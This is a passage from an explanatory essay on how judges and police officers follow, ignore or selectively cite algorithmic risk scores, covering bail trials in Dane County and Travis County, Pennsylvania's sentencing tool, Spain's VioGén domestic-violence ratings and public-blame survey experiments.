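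Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that nine in ten judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. They studied different judges and a different algorithm, but the choice of cut-off may also help to explain why the Dane County finding differs. A judge who receives many unnecessarily harsh recommendations has more chances to improve on them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's inputs for each person, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It also chose needless cash bail substantially more often than the commissioner, and its overall error rate was higher. The test used a model from 2024 and a single prompt, which left out the lawyers' arguments and any figures on how often people in the county miss court. The result is therefore weak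 evidence about what a newer or better-informed model would do.

Accountability is another reason, besides accuracy, to leave the decision with a person. In a talk at MIT presenting the study, Imai (2025) noted that we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable".

### The final report

The full trial lasted about two and a half years, and researchers reported its results to the county in January 2024. In the summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) broadly confirm the interim findings. Commissioners' decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. The researchers detected no change in new crime, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. In the PSA group, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group.

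Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it. About 13 in every 100 people with this score therefore had to find money because the court had seen the PSA, usually a fairly small sum. The share given bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, while the share given higher bail hardly changed. People with low scores were more likely to benefit. Across the county, there was no measurable reduction in crime or missed hearings.

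Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than those with low scores. That comparison covers only people who spent at least one day out of jail, so the selective labels problem may distort it. If commissioners mainly released high scorers who had reassuring circumstances, such as a steady job, the scores would look less informative than they were.

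The other explanation is that cash bail changes little. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would miss court or commit a crime on a signature bond but not if they had to post cash. The rest would behave the same way whichever the commissioner chose. If that is right, even a very accurate score could not have reduced crime or missed hearings much.

It also exposes a weakness that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge in their definition of a correct decision. Their analysis counts it as correct to demand cash from someone who would miss court anyway, even though the demand prevents nothing.

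### One county and few commissioners

Few people made the decisions in this trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) states that only one judge took part, although the final report and county documents refer to "Commissioners". Either way, hundreds of hearings before the same few people give a good estimate of how those people responded to the score, but a much poorer estimate of how judges elsewhere would respond, because judges can differ widely, as they did in Virginia.

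The analysis also assumes that the printout affects a defendant only through the commissioner's decision. That could be wrong if a defendant behaved differently because he knew about the recommendation. The man in Asmus's courtroom knew about his because the commissioner mentioned it aloud. It seems unlikely that many people changed their behaviour for this reason, but the trial could not rule it out.

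Raji and Liu raise a more serious problem. A standard analysis assumes that a printout in one case doesn't affect the decision in another. But the same commissioner saw cases with and without the PSA. After reading many printouts, the commissioner may learn which facts lead to a high score and apply that lesson to cases without one. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the PSA's influence.

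The share of cases with a score may also affect whether judges use it. Raji and Liu argue that judges want to be consistent, so one who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it in all of them. In their simplest model, a judge starts to follow recommendations once the share of cases with one passes a threshold. A commissioner with a threshold of 60% would ignore the PSA in a trial that provides it in half of all cases, and the researchers would find no influence. If the county then provided it in every case, she would follow every recommendation.

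In their other two models, a judge's deference depends on the tool's output and accuracy so far. She may have limited capacity to act on warnings, so she follows the tool less when a larger share of people are labelled high-risk. She may also trust it less when a larger share of its predictions turn out to be wrong. Either is plausible in Dane County, where the formula recommended cash bail considerably more often than the commissioner thought necessary.

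Raji and Liu used simulations based on data from the trial to show that such habits could distort its results, but they did not show that any commissioner had them. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected the next and found evidence consistent with no such effect. Still, the trial measured the influence of a score that was available half the time. On 3 January 2020 the county began to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, a situation the trial could not test.

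Trials in other places could show whether Dane County is typical. The researchers' slides for the county, *Dane County PSA RCT Update* (Greiner and Griffin, 2018), list related trials under way or planned in Iowa and Utah. One Iowa county planned to assign people rather than cases to each group, so that someone arrested twice would have a score at both hearings or at neither. That would not solve the problem that Raji and Liu describe, since the same judge would still see people from both groups. Raji and Liu point to designs in which the share of cases with a score varies between decision-makers.

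### Travis County: an effect that lasted two months

Travis County, Texas, had no research-based risk score until 14 January 2013. From that day, it assessed more than three-quarters of the people booked into its jail. A 2018 working paper by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers describes the change. Officers used a tool from Ohio that gives points for age at arrest, missed court dates, earlier time in jail, employment, housing and drug abuse. They sorted people into low, moderate and high risk and often recommended either release or detention. If they recommended release, they passed the recommendation on to a judge.

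The researchers compared people booked just before the change with people booked just after it. The county had not announced the exact date, and it is very unlikely that anyone timed an arrest around it. The two groups were also similar in nearly every recorded characteristic.

In the published article, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) report that release on a bond that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. These are relative changes, so if 60 in 100 people would have got such a bond before the policy, about 64 would have got one afterwards. Neither change lasted more than two months. The policy did not increase violent crime before trial, although there were some signs of an increase in nonviolent crime.

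Overall release rates may have moved in Travis County because the recommendations that reached judges favoured release. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail for more than a third of people, and the harsher decisions offset the more lenient ones. The two counties also differed in their tools, courts and earlier release rates, so this is only one possible explanation.

The Wisconsin results are averages over a year or more, so they don't show whether the effect faded as it did in Texas. An average of 5.6 percentage points could mean a steady, modest influence, or a strong one that faded after the first few months. In Travis County, researchers had to rely on a comparison across dates, which becomes less reliable as time passes and other things change. Dane County's odd-numbered cases provide a comparison group for every month of the trial, so its records could show whether the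 influence faded there too.

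## Pennsylvania and four large US courts: judges who ignore the score or invoke it selectively

Sentencing judges in Pennsylvania have had a risk tool since July 2020, but it apparently never had an effect, unlike the score in Travis County, whose effect faded within two months. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the Pennsylvania judges for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that nearly all ignored the tool.

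### A box marked "Additional Information"

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool for judges. Lawmakers wanted to curb a rising prison population by identifying offenders who could safely be given sentences other than prison. Nine years later the commission approved a formula by seven votes to two, while critics objected that the data were discriminatory and that the tool could put more people in prison (Associated Press, 2019, *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*).

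The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument is a points checklist, unlike the machine-learning system at the state's parole board. It counts age, sex, earlier convictions, the type of offence, multiple current convictions and any juvenile record. Age adds five points for a defendant under 21 and none for one over 49. The total, from 0 to 18, places the defendant at low, typical or high risk of another conviction within three years of leaving prison.

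The sentencing guideline form has a small box that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk and "NA" if the risk is typical. A 55-year-old first offender and a 20-year-old with several convictions could therefore get the same label, and the judge does not see the total score or the risk level. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to find out more before sentencing, usually by ordering a presentence report. For the tool to change a sentence, the judge has to notice the box, order a report she would not otherwise have ordered, and read something in it that changes her mind.

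An earlier version of the commission's tool would have given judges the score and a chart comparing the defendant with other offenders. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile, from civil liberties groups, academics and local organisations. Many argued that the tool would reproduce racial bias in the criminal records. Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to adopt a tool, so they removed the most disputed parts one by one, including the score and the chart. They also switched from predicting arrests to predicting convictions, because arrests depend more on where the police look.

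A 2019 audit by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University led the commission to scale back the tool further. It dropped a separate scale for violent crime, which had wrongly flagged too many people, and raised the cut-off for high risk. It rejected the auditors' advice to abolish the high-risk category and to stop using sex as a factor. Probation officers had complained that they would have to write more reports, and they got no extra money for the work.

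The instrument still seems to be in force. The 2026 text of Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* contains the legislature's order, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page lists the tool as effective from 1 July 2020, with no sign of a repeal. Neither source shows whether judges have started to look at the box since Pruss spoke to them.

### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored it

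Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed to be interviewed came from Philadelphia, Allegheny County and three smaller counties. Her 23 interviewees also included three probation officers and four current or former members of the commission's staff. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it had affected whether they ordered a report.

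Fifteen volunteers are a small sample, but judges interested in risk tools were probably more likely to agree to an interview about one. Some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool. The commission's own figures are consistent with the interviews. Under 204 Pa. Code § 305.2, the commission must study the tool's impact after the first year, and its initial analysis in 2021 showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

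Most of the judges had no use for the advice. Some already ordered a report in every trial case, others only in serious cases or almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half had a low opinion of the reports. In Philadelphia and Allegheny County, among others, a report contains much that a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. It can also take 60 days or more to prepare, which matters to someone in jail who faces a short sentence. One judge refused to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so".

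Many judges also had little idea what the tool was. Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was on the form. One did not believe the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. Another judge was attending an online session in the background while talking to Pruss, which suggests that judicial training may have had limits even without the disruption.

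Psychologists call a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice "algorithm aversion" and usually attribute it to a lack of confidence in the algorithm. Pruss argues that this explains little here. Four of her judges were outspoken supporters of risk assessment, yet only one regularly consulted this tool. A narrow majority of the 15 favoured risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, and many wanted more data when passing sentence, for example on how different sentences affect reoffending. Doubts about accuracy or bias tended to come up later in the interviews, when she asked about other concerns. She attributes the judges' limited use of the tool to each county's settled habits about reports, the changes the commission made under pressure, and poor communication of information to judges.

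This explanation of why the box had no effect is persuasive, but it doesn't quite rule out distrust as a factor. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore the humanity of the person in front of them, and one said in the first seconds of the conversation that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Distrust had also affected the form earlier, when public critics persuaded the commission to remove the score from it.

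Pruss, who discloses that she has joined campaigns against such technology, concludes that states should abandon risk tools because they cost a lot and change little. Her evidence from Pennsylvania supports a narrower claim, because judges there never received a usable score. Their indifference does not show how they would have treated one.

### Bail judges with five minutes and a score

Judges in four other courts did get scores, but had much less time to consider them. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in large urban counties in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. The interviews were held by video between July 2022 and July 2023 and averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also spoke to 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours watching hearings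 in the Midwestern court. The study refers to the counties by region and to the judges by common surnames.

Each court used a different tool. The Midwestern court's tool relied on age, charges and criminal record, while others added factors such as employment, drug use or family life. Hearings typically took about five minutes. Before a hearing began, the judge often had only the police account of the arrest. In three of the counties, a shortage of public defenders left some people without a lawyer.

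Judges relied on the score most when they were short of time or information. Judge Brown said that when he had prepared for a hearing, he looked for the facts behind a high score and decided whether he agreed with it. When he came to court unprepared, he went straight to the number. Judge Williams doubted her county's tool because some of its data came from defendants' own answers, but she still found very high and very low scores useful. Brown's use of the score when unprepared comes closest to deference in the strict sense, though we can't know from an interview what he would have decided without it.

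Other remarks sound like deference to the score but may not be. Judge Miller advised following the tool for "somebody that you're going to give a [recognizance bond] to" (release on a promise to return), saying its data were more accurate than a judge's gut. But if the judge was going to release that person anyway, the score didn't affect that decision, though it may have affected the conditions of release.

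Judges who set a score aside usually thought it had counted the wrong things. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The defendant's long criminal record had produced a high score and a recommendation of the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring, which Garcia refused to follow. She also thought the tool missed dangers because it did not count weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched a lawyer argue before her that a man accused of a violent offence involving a high-capacity gun magazine should be released because of his low score. Garcia interrupted the lawyer and ordered the man detained.

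Garcia overrode the tool in opposite directions, each time for a reason a lawyer could dispute. Esthappan is more troubled that, across cases, judges decided for themselves which charges they could trust the tool with, often on moral grounds, although the courts had introduced it to make such decisions more uniform.

### Fear of the newspaper

Judges in the Southern and Western counties had to stand for re-election. Those in the South spoke of a rule named after the local newspaper. One explained that they didn't want to be in it tomorrow for a decision made today. Judge Jones said that releasing someone who then hurts another person was a "worst nightmare", and said of news stories about such cases, "that could have been any of us". The judges described no comparable scrutiny when people were jailed for no good reason.

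A score offers some protection against that nightmare. Judge Hall said that when he intended to set a bond but the victim wanted the defendant locked up, he sometimes explained that the law and the score guided him. He said the score helped him defend his decision, not that it had changed his mind. His account is useful because judges seldom admit to using scores this way.

Most of the hearings that Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When a score did not support the decision a judge wanted, the judge set it aside with the phrase "despite the risk score" and a few words about the case. The opening statement thus lent scientific authority to the whole session, including the decisions that went against the score.

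Esthappan concludes from this that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimate punitive decisions. A high score supports a judge who wants to detain someone. A low score does little to stop her, because she takes a political risk only if she releases someone with a high score, not if she is stricter than the tool advised. The tool can therefore make detention easier to defend, although many reformers hoped it would reduce detention.

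The interviews are stronger evidence of selectivity than of harshness. Hall, who gave the plainest example of using a score as cover, used it for a release, and Garcia's detention order went against a score. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure how these habits affect who goes to jail, and suggests analysing court transcripts to find out. The judges were also describing their own conduct, and people tend to describe themselves favourably.

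### Citing a score is not the same as following it

A judge who invokes the score selectively has already made up her mind, so she is not deferring to it. The table sets out three invented cases that all end in detention.

| Decision without the score | Score | What the judge gives as her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | High | The score |
| Release | High | The score |
| Detain | Low | The charge, "despite the score" |

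The judge deferred to the score only in the second case, because the score changed the decision only there. The record looks the same in both cases, so a researcher who counted how often judges agreed with the score would group them together, and a defendant could not tell them apart.

In the first case, the judge cites the score to justify detention and leaves her actual reason unstated. She may have thought the charge too serious, or she may have been worried about press coverage. Suppose the defendant's lawyer then proves that the score counted someone else's conviction. The judge can find another ground for detention, because the score was never her reason, and the lawyer has had no chance to answer the actual one. This is roughly the reverse of the problem in Wisconsin, where a judge could let COMPAS raise a sentence and then give other reasons that would hold up on appeal.

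Citing the score after deciding also complicates the idea of reputational cover. In Albright's model of Kentucky, the prospect of shared blame changes what the judge decides. A judge who decides first and cites the score afterwards hopes for the same protection, but the score doesn't change her decision. The same court may have both kinds of judge, and one judge may do both in different cases.

Judges can hardly use Pennsylvania's box to justify a prison term, because it contains the words "Additional Information" rather than a score. By removing the score, the commission made the tool less useful as advice, but it also left judges with almost nothing to use as an excuse. A little of that danger remains. One judge told Pruss that colleagues know the box comes from a risk tool and may take the words as a hint that the defendant is dangerous.

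### What overriding costs

The judges in these interviews generally thought well of their own discretion, and seven of Pruss's 15 considered their sentencing better than other judges'. Interviews cannot show whether judges improve on a tool when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, offers the most direct test, and finds that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. That finding is unchanged in the version the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper.

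The study covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The top score for a new arrest produced a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16% of cases. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers.

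Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. The tool still influenced them, since the share of people released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

To evaluate the overrides fairly, the researchers had to separate disagreement about how many defendants to release from disagreement about how the tool ranked them. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 80 people with the lowest scores. If she had disagreed with it only about how many to release, she would have released the same 80. If only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have missed court or been arrested again, her changes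 to the ranking made the outcome worse.

She jailed some of those 80, so the selective labels problem arises here too, but the court's rota helps to solve it. Within a shift, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar people. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how almost the whole group behaves. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody.

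The line gave a failure rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with an actual rate of 15.9% among those judges released. Although judges had detained 17% of defendants, the people they released were, on this estimate, slightly worse risks than the average defendant. Releasing everyone would still have led to more failures in total, about 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because some of the people judges detained would also have failed.

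At the same release rates, judges' decisions led to a failure rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people at random, but the margin of error is wide, running from about 40% to nearly all judges. The estimate that 90% did worse than the algorithm is more certain. In the Dane County comparison, the formula's strict cut-off counted against it. That problem doesn't arise here, because the algorithm is compared with each judge at that judge's own release rate.

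Judges may have aims other than prediction. Virginia's judges seem to have spared young offenders on purpose, which is a legitimate aim at sentencing. Bail law in this city, however, lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests and when they weighted each failure by its cost to society, so a greater concern about violence than about missed hearings does not seem to explain them.

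### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for people with similar scores and records. Experience, politics, sex and race did not predict which judges were better, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, so the difference between judges was not just luck.

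This comparison uses a looser definition of "better" than the 10% figure does. Because the estimates for single judges are imprecise, the researchers put a judge in the better group if the chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some judges in that group may therefore be mediocre, although the group as a whole beat the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release someone with no telephone number or an address in another state, though neither is strong evidence of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers that a defendant had threatened someone or was mentally ill. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, even though the report had no information about what the defendant could pay. The better judges more often required drug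 treatment, supervision or no contact with the victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

The weaker judges also released fewer people after violent cases unrelated to the defendants before them. After a hearing in which someone already on release faced a new charge of homicide or another serious violent crime, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not measurably change. Usually a different judge had released the person facing the new charge, so the case was not evidence about the weaker judges' own past decisions. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants. Most of the defendants who would otherwise have been released had low scores, and the algorithm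 had recommended releasing them.

The researchers think that a vivid case stays in a judge's mind and makes the next defendant look more dangerous. Judge Jones's remark about the news suggests another explanation: judges worry about ending up in the headlines themselves. Court records cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a low score did not reassure the weaker judges when they were most anxious.

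Nobody can identify the better judges in advance, so a court that made every recommendation binding would prevent many bad overrides but also the good ones that only a minority of judges make. The researchers instead suggest training judges, with regular feedback on which of the people they released went on to fail, and adding to the algorithm the facts that the better judges already use. But that feedback would not reveal needless detentions.

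## Spain: low risk ratings and women killed afterwards

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner or former partner, the police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that he will attack her again. The rating determines how closely they protect her, and it also goes to the judge who decides whether to order the man to stay away. A low rating can therefore leave her without help, whereas a low score in American courts usually helps the defendant. In 2016 a judge refused to issue such an order for a woman with the lowest possible rating, and her husband killed her a month later.

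### From the police station to the judge

The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. By January 2025 the police had used it for more than 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), the protocol now in force. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own systems.

A police officer fills in the questionnaire, never the woman herself. It has 35 questions, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, covering the violence, the man's access to weapons, his mental health and whether the woman is leaving him. The officer marks each risk factor as present, absent or unknown, and a formula converts the answers into a risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that a psychologist who has long been in charge of the system called it a "simple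 algorithm" but declined to disclose the formula. The formula does not learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed.

Each level comes with compulsory police measures, added to those of the levels below. The table gives the main ones in the 2025 protocol.

| Level | Protection | Reassessment within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
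| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home and work, an escort to court if needed | 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for electronic tracking | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

The officer can raise the level if something outside the questionnaire suggests greater danger, but cannot lower it.

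González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018) explain in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* that informing judges has long been one of the system's purposes. The police file for the court includes an automatically generated report with the risk level and the answer to every question. Spanish judges therefore see much more than Kentucky's bail judges, who heard only a risk level over the telephone. If the answers suggest that the violence could become lethal, the report warns the judge and recommends further assessment. The police send the judge later reassessments only if the risk has gone up.

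A judge can grant a protection order only if there are reasonable signs of a crime and the victim is in an "objective situation of risk". The rating covers only the risk and does not bind the judge. A judge who refuses an order to a woman with a low rating may have found too little evidence of a crime.

### Why 95% acceptance does not prove deference

Officers leave VioGén's rating unchanged about 95% of the time. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), a report by the algorithm auditor Eticas, attributes the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials still gave the same figure in 2024, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. Eticas concludes that officers treat the rating as more than a recommendation and are delegating their judgment to the system.

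The figure measures agreement rather than deference, since officers might often have chosen the same level on their own. Officers also supply the answers used to calculate the rating, so one who believes that a woman is in danger can mark a doubtful risk factor as present, get a higher level and accept it. The officer's judgment then affects the result without being recorded as an override. Officers who think a rating is too high have to leave it alone, because the rules only allow them to raise it. To measure deference, researchers could ask officers in a random sample of cases to write down their own rating before they see the system's.

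Critics told AlgorithmWatch that some officers rely blindly on the system's risk rating and that few have training in violence against women. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers question the system less as their workload grows. In Málaga, one specialist unit handles about ten new reports a day.

The 95% figure is for police officers, and there is no comparable figure for judges. Judges grant about 71% of requested protection orders, but this average does not show how often they refuse women at each risk level. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the courts or the police. If the ministry released the underlying scores, researchers could compare women just above and just below a cut-off, as they did with defendants in Virginia.

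### A request refused in September 2016

The best-documented case is the subject of a National Court ruling of 30 September 2020. Magro Servet, a judge of Spain's Supreme Court, quotes the ruling at length in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (2021).

On 17 September 2016 a woman whom the ruling calls Raquel went to the Guardia Civil, a national police force, in Sanlúcar la Mayor near Seville. She reported her husband for violence and asked for a protection order. She said he had punched her in the face and forced her to have sex. A medical report recorded scratches on her neck and chest, a bruise under her left eye and a swollen cheek. VioGén rated her risk as *no apreciado*, or "not detected", then the lowest of five levels, and the officers did not raise it. The local judge refused the order, and nobody appealed.

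Five days after the complaint, Raquel's husband walked uninvited into a municipal office where staff were interviewing her. They saw her tremble, cry and wet herself, and she told them that he had tried to kill his first wife. The Guardia Civil was in contact with that office on 10 October but did not change her risk rating, and six days later her husband stabbed her to death.

The rating's influence on the judge is uncertain. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020), an agency report, says that the request failed because the husband had no criminal record and officers thought Raquel faced little risk. Her family argued in court that the rating had directly caused the refusal, but the National Court called it useful specialist advice that was not decisive for the judge, who had also heard Raquel in person. The rating probably counted against her, but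 there is no evidence that a higher one would have led the judge to grant the order.

The label "risk not detected" may have caused some of the harm. By law, the judge must decide whether there is an objective situation of risk, and the label sounds like an answer to that question. Yet according to ministry figures, about 8% of women in that group later reported further harm, as did 14% of those in the "low" group. Judges might have been more cautious if they had read that about one in twelve women in the "risk not detected" group later reported further harm.

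### Who answered for Raquel's death

Her husband received a 28-year prison sentence and killed himself in May 2020. The National Court also counted the judge's refusal of the order and the Guardia Civil's failure to recognise the risk among the events that led to her death.

Raquel's family had sued over the police's work, not the judge's decision. In Spain, a family seeking compensation for a wrong judicial decision must first obtain a declaration of judicial error in a separate procedure. The Council of State, which advises the government, proposed rejecting the family's claim. Its majority thought the rating could not have caused the death because it was only a preliminary step before the judge's decision, and pointed the family towards a claim for judicial error.

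The National Court disagreed because the rating also affected police protection, independently of the judge. The lowest level brought minimal protection and, without a court order, no date for a reassessment. If the officers had recognised the risk, the police could have protected Raquel even after the judge refused. The court could therefore hold the Interior Ministry liable without showing that the judge had relied on the rating.

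A dissenting opinion at the Council of State, which the court endorsed, notes that the officers had not looked for witnesses, although the husband's mother had seen the assault. They also had not asked for his record in the Dominican Republic, where he had served as a police officer. The opinion concludes that a proper investigation would have led to a rating of "high" or "extreme". It also argues that the killing alone proves the rating wrong, but this is weaker, because some women whose risk really is low will still be harmed.

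The court ordered the ministry to pay €70,000 to each of Raquel's two children and €20,000 to each of her parents. The total of €180,000 was a little under half of what they had claimed. In setting the sum, the court considered that the police had caused the death only indirectly and that the killer's act and the judge's refusal had also contributed.

The court criticised how the police had investigated and assessed the danger, so Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* is misleading when it describes the compensation as being for an "error of calculation". The reasoning that Magro Servet quotes does not examine the formula, and the formula's designers did not have to defend it. The quoted reasoning also leaves open whether better answers would have produced a higher risk level or whether an officer would have had to raise it by hand.

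The ministry paid compensation for the death four years later, but it could not tell the family why the judge had refused the order. A judge has to give reasons for such a refusal, and these could have been tested on appeal, but they went unexamined.

### Two later refusals

In February 2018 a psychologist named Itziar P. reported her husband's threats to the police in Castellón, and the officer's report rated the risk "low". She asked a judge to bar him from visiting their two daughters. AlgorithmWatch reports that the judge refused, partly because of the police rating. In September he killed both girls, aged six and two, while they were staying with him. The police questionnaire behind the rating was designed to predict another assault on the woman, not violence against her children. A warning about children at risk was added only in the March 2019 revision.

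In January 2025 a woman named Lina reported threats from her former partner in Benalmádena. VioGén rated her risk as "medium", which gave the police 30 days to follow up instead of the week allowed for "high". A court in Málaga denied her a restraining order. She died three weeks later in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner.

The judge in Lina's case did not speak to the BBC, but another judge at the Málaga court, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, did. She said that VioGén was one of several things she considered in her decisions. By her own account, she sometimes grants orders to women rated "negligible" or "low", and sometimes finds no danger to a woman rated "medium" or "high".

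After Lina's death, people on social media attacked the judge who had refused her request. Lina's "medium" rating evidently gave the judge little of the reputational cover that Albright suspects risk scores give judges in Kentucky. A police chief in Málaga said the only guilty party was the person who killed Lina. That is a fair answer about guilt, but it does not explain why the police and the court gave her so little protection.

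### The redesign of 2025

The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the risk level "not detected". The Interior Ministry acknowledges that the name seemed inconsistent with the serious attacks that sometimes followed. The lowest level is now "low", and women at that level are due a reassessment within 90 days even if they have no court order.

This would have only partly helped someone in Raquel's position. The police can still close a case at the lowest risk level if no court measures are in force. They must first contact the woman at least once, reassess her risk after the court refuses protection, and conclude that the conditions for another assault are absent. Those steps would have given the Guardia Civil another chance to notice the danger, but the outcome would still have depended on the officers' judgment.

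The protocol also states that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. On paper, this answers Eticas's question about who is responsible for a rating. In practice, an officer who disagrees with the system can only raise the risk level. VioGén is likely to count as a high-risk system, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), so European law may add further duties of human oversight.

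In 2018, Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén, but it never took place. Eticas then did an external audit without access to the formula or the data, using public information and interviews with women who had been through the system. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the results because the audit did not use VioGén's data. He also fears that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system. The BBC reported after Lina's death that there had still been no independent audit of the algorithm.

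### The errors that stay hidden

By 2024, at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that 55 of the women had been rated at "negligible" or "low" risk. How strongly this counts against VioGén depends on what share of all the women assessed had such ratings.

A system can rank women's risk correctly and still give low ratings to most of those who are later killed, if it gives low ratings to far more women overall. In an invented example, 80,000 women have low ratings and two in every 10,000 of them are killed, while 20,000 women have higher ratings and six in every 10,000 are killed. That makes 16 deaths in the first group and 12 in the second, although a woman with a higher rating is three times as likely to be killed. To give all 16 more protection in advance,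 the police would have to give it to all 80,000 women with low ratings.

VioGén seems to rank women by risk reasonably well. A 2017 study by López-Ossorio and his team found AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8 for new assaults. However, the researchers who tested the system were also running it. Protection also makes any such test harder to interpret. If a woman with a high rating gets a police guard and is not attacked, either the guard prevented an attack or there was never going to be one. Cash bail hid outcomes in Dane County in the same way.

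When a woman is wrongly rated low risk, the error can end in her death, a public trial and a claim against the ministry. A rating that is too high is harder to notice because the absence of violence usually looks like successful protection. It can still do considerable harm to people who seldom appear in the news, such as a man who must stay away from his home without good reason, or another woman whose police patrol comes less often. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) reports that around 60,000 cases are active at any time and that they require a huge amount of police resources.

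Officers may raise a rating but not lower it, which guards against the more visible error of underestimating the risk. The 2019 revision also made the system more cautious, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. This may well have saved lives, but to protect more women closely, the police need more officers or must do less for each woman. Judges, too, would rather grant an unnecessary protection order than refuse one and see the woman killed. That should make them hesitate to refuse an order because of a low rating, but a judge in Castellón refused one at least partly for that reason.

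## Survey experiments: whom the public blames

Albright's explanation of Kentucky's bail decisions depends on judges expecting less blame when they follow a recommendation, and it could hold even if that expectation is wrong. Researchers can test whether the public blames such judges less by describing the same bad outcome to different groups of people and changing only the advice the judge received.

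Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, ran two survey experiments in the United States. They preregistered both, recording their predictions before they analysed the answers.

### A drunk driver on probation

Respondents read a story about a man convicted of repeat drunk driving. The judge grants him probation, and he later causes another drunk-driving crash that kills a pedestrian. The story resembles Surden's example of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score, although the researchers did not know of that example when they designed the study.

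The first experiment had seven versions of the story. In one, the judge decides alone. In the other six, the judge gets advice from a computer algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects. In all seven, the judge chooses probation and the pedestrian dies.

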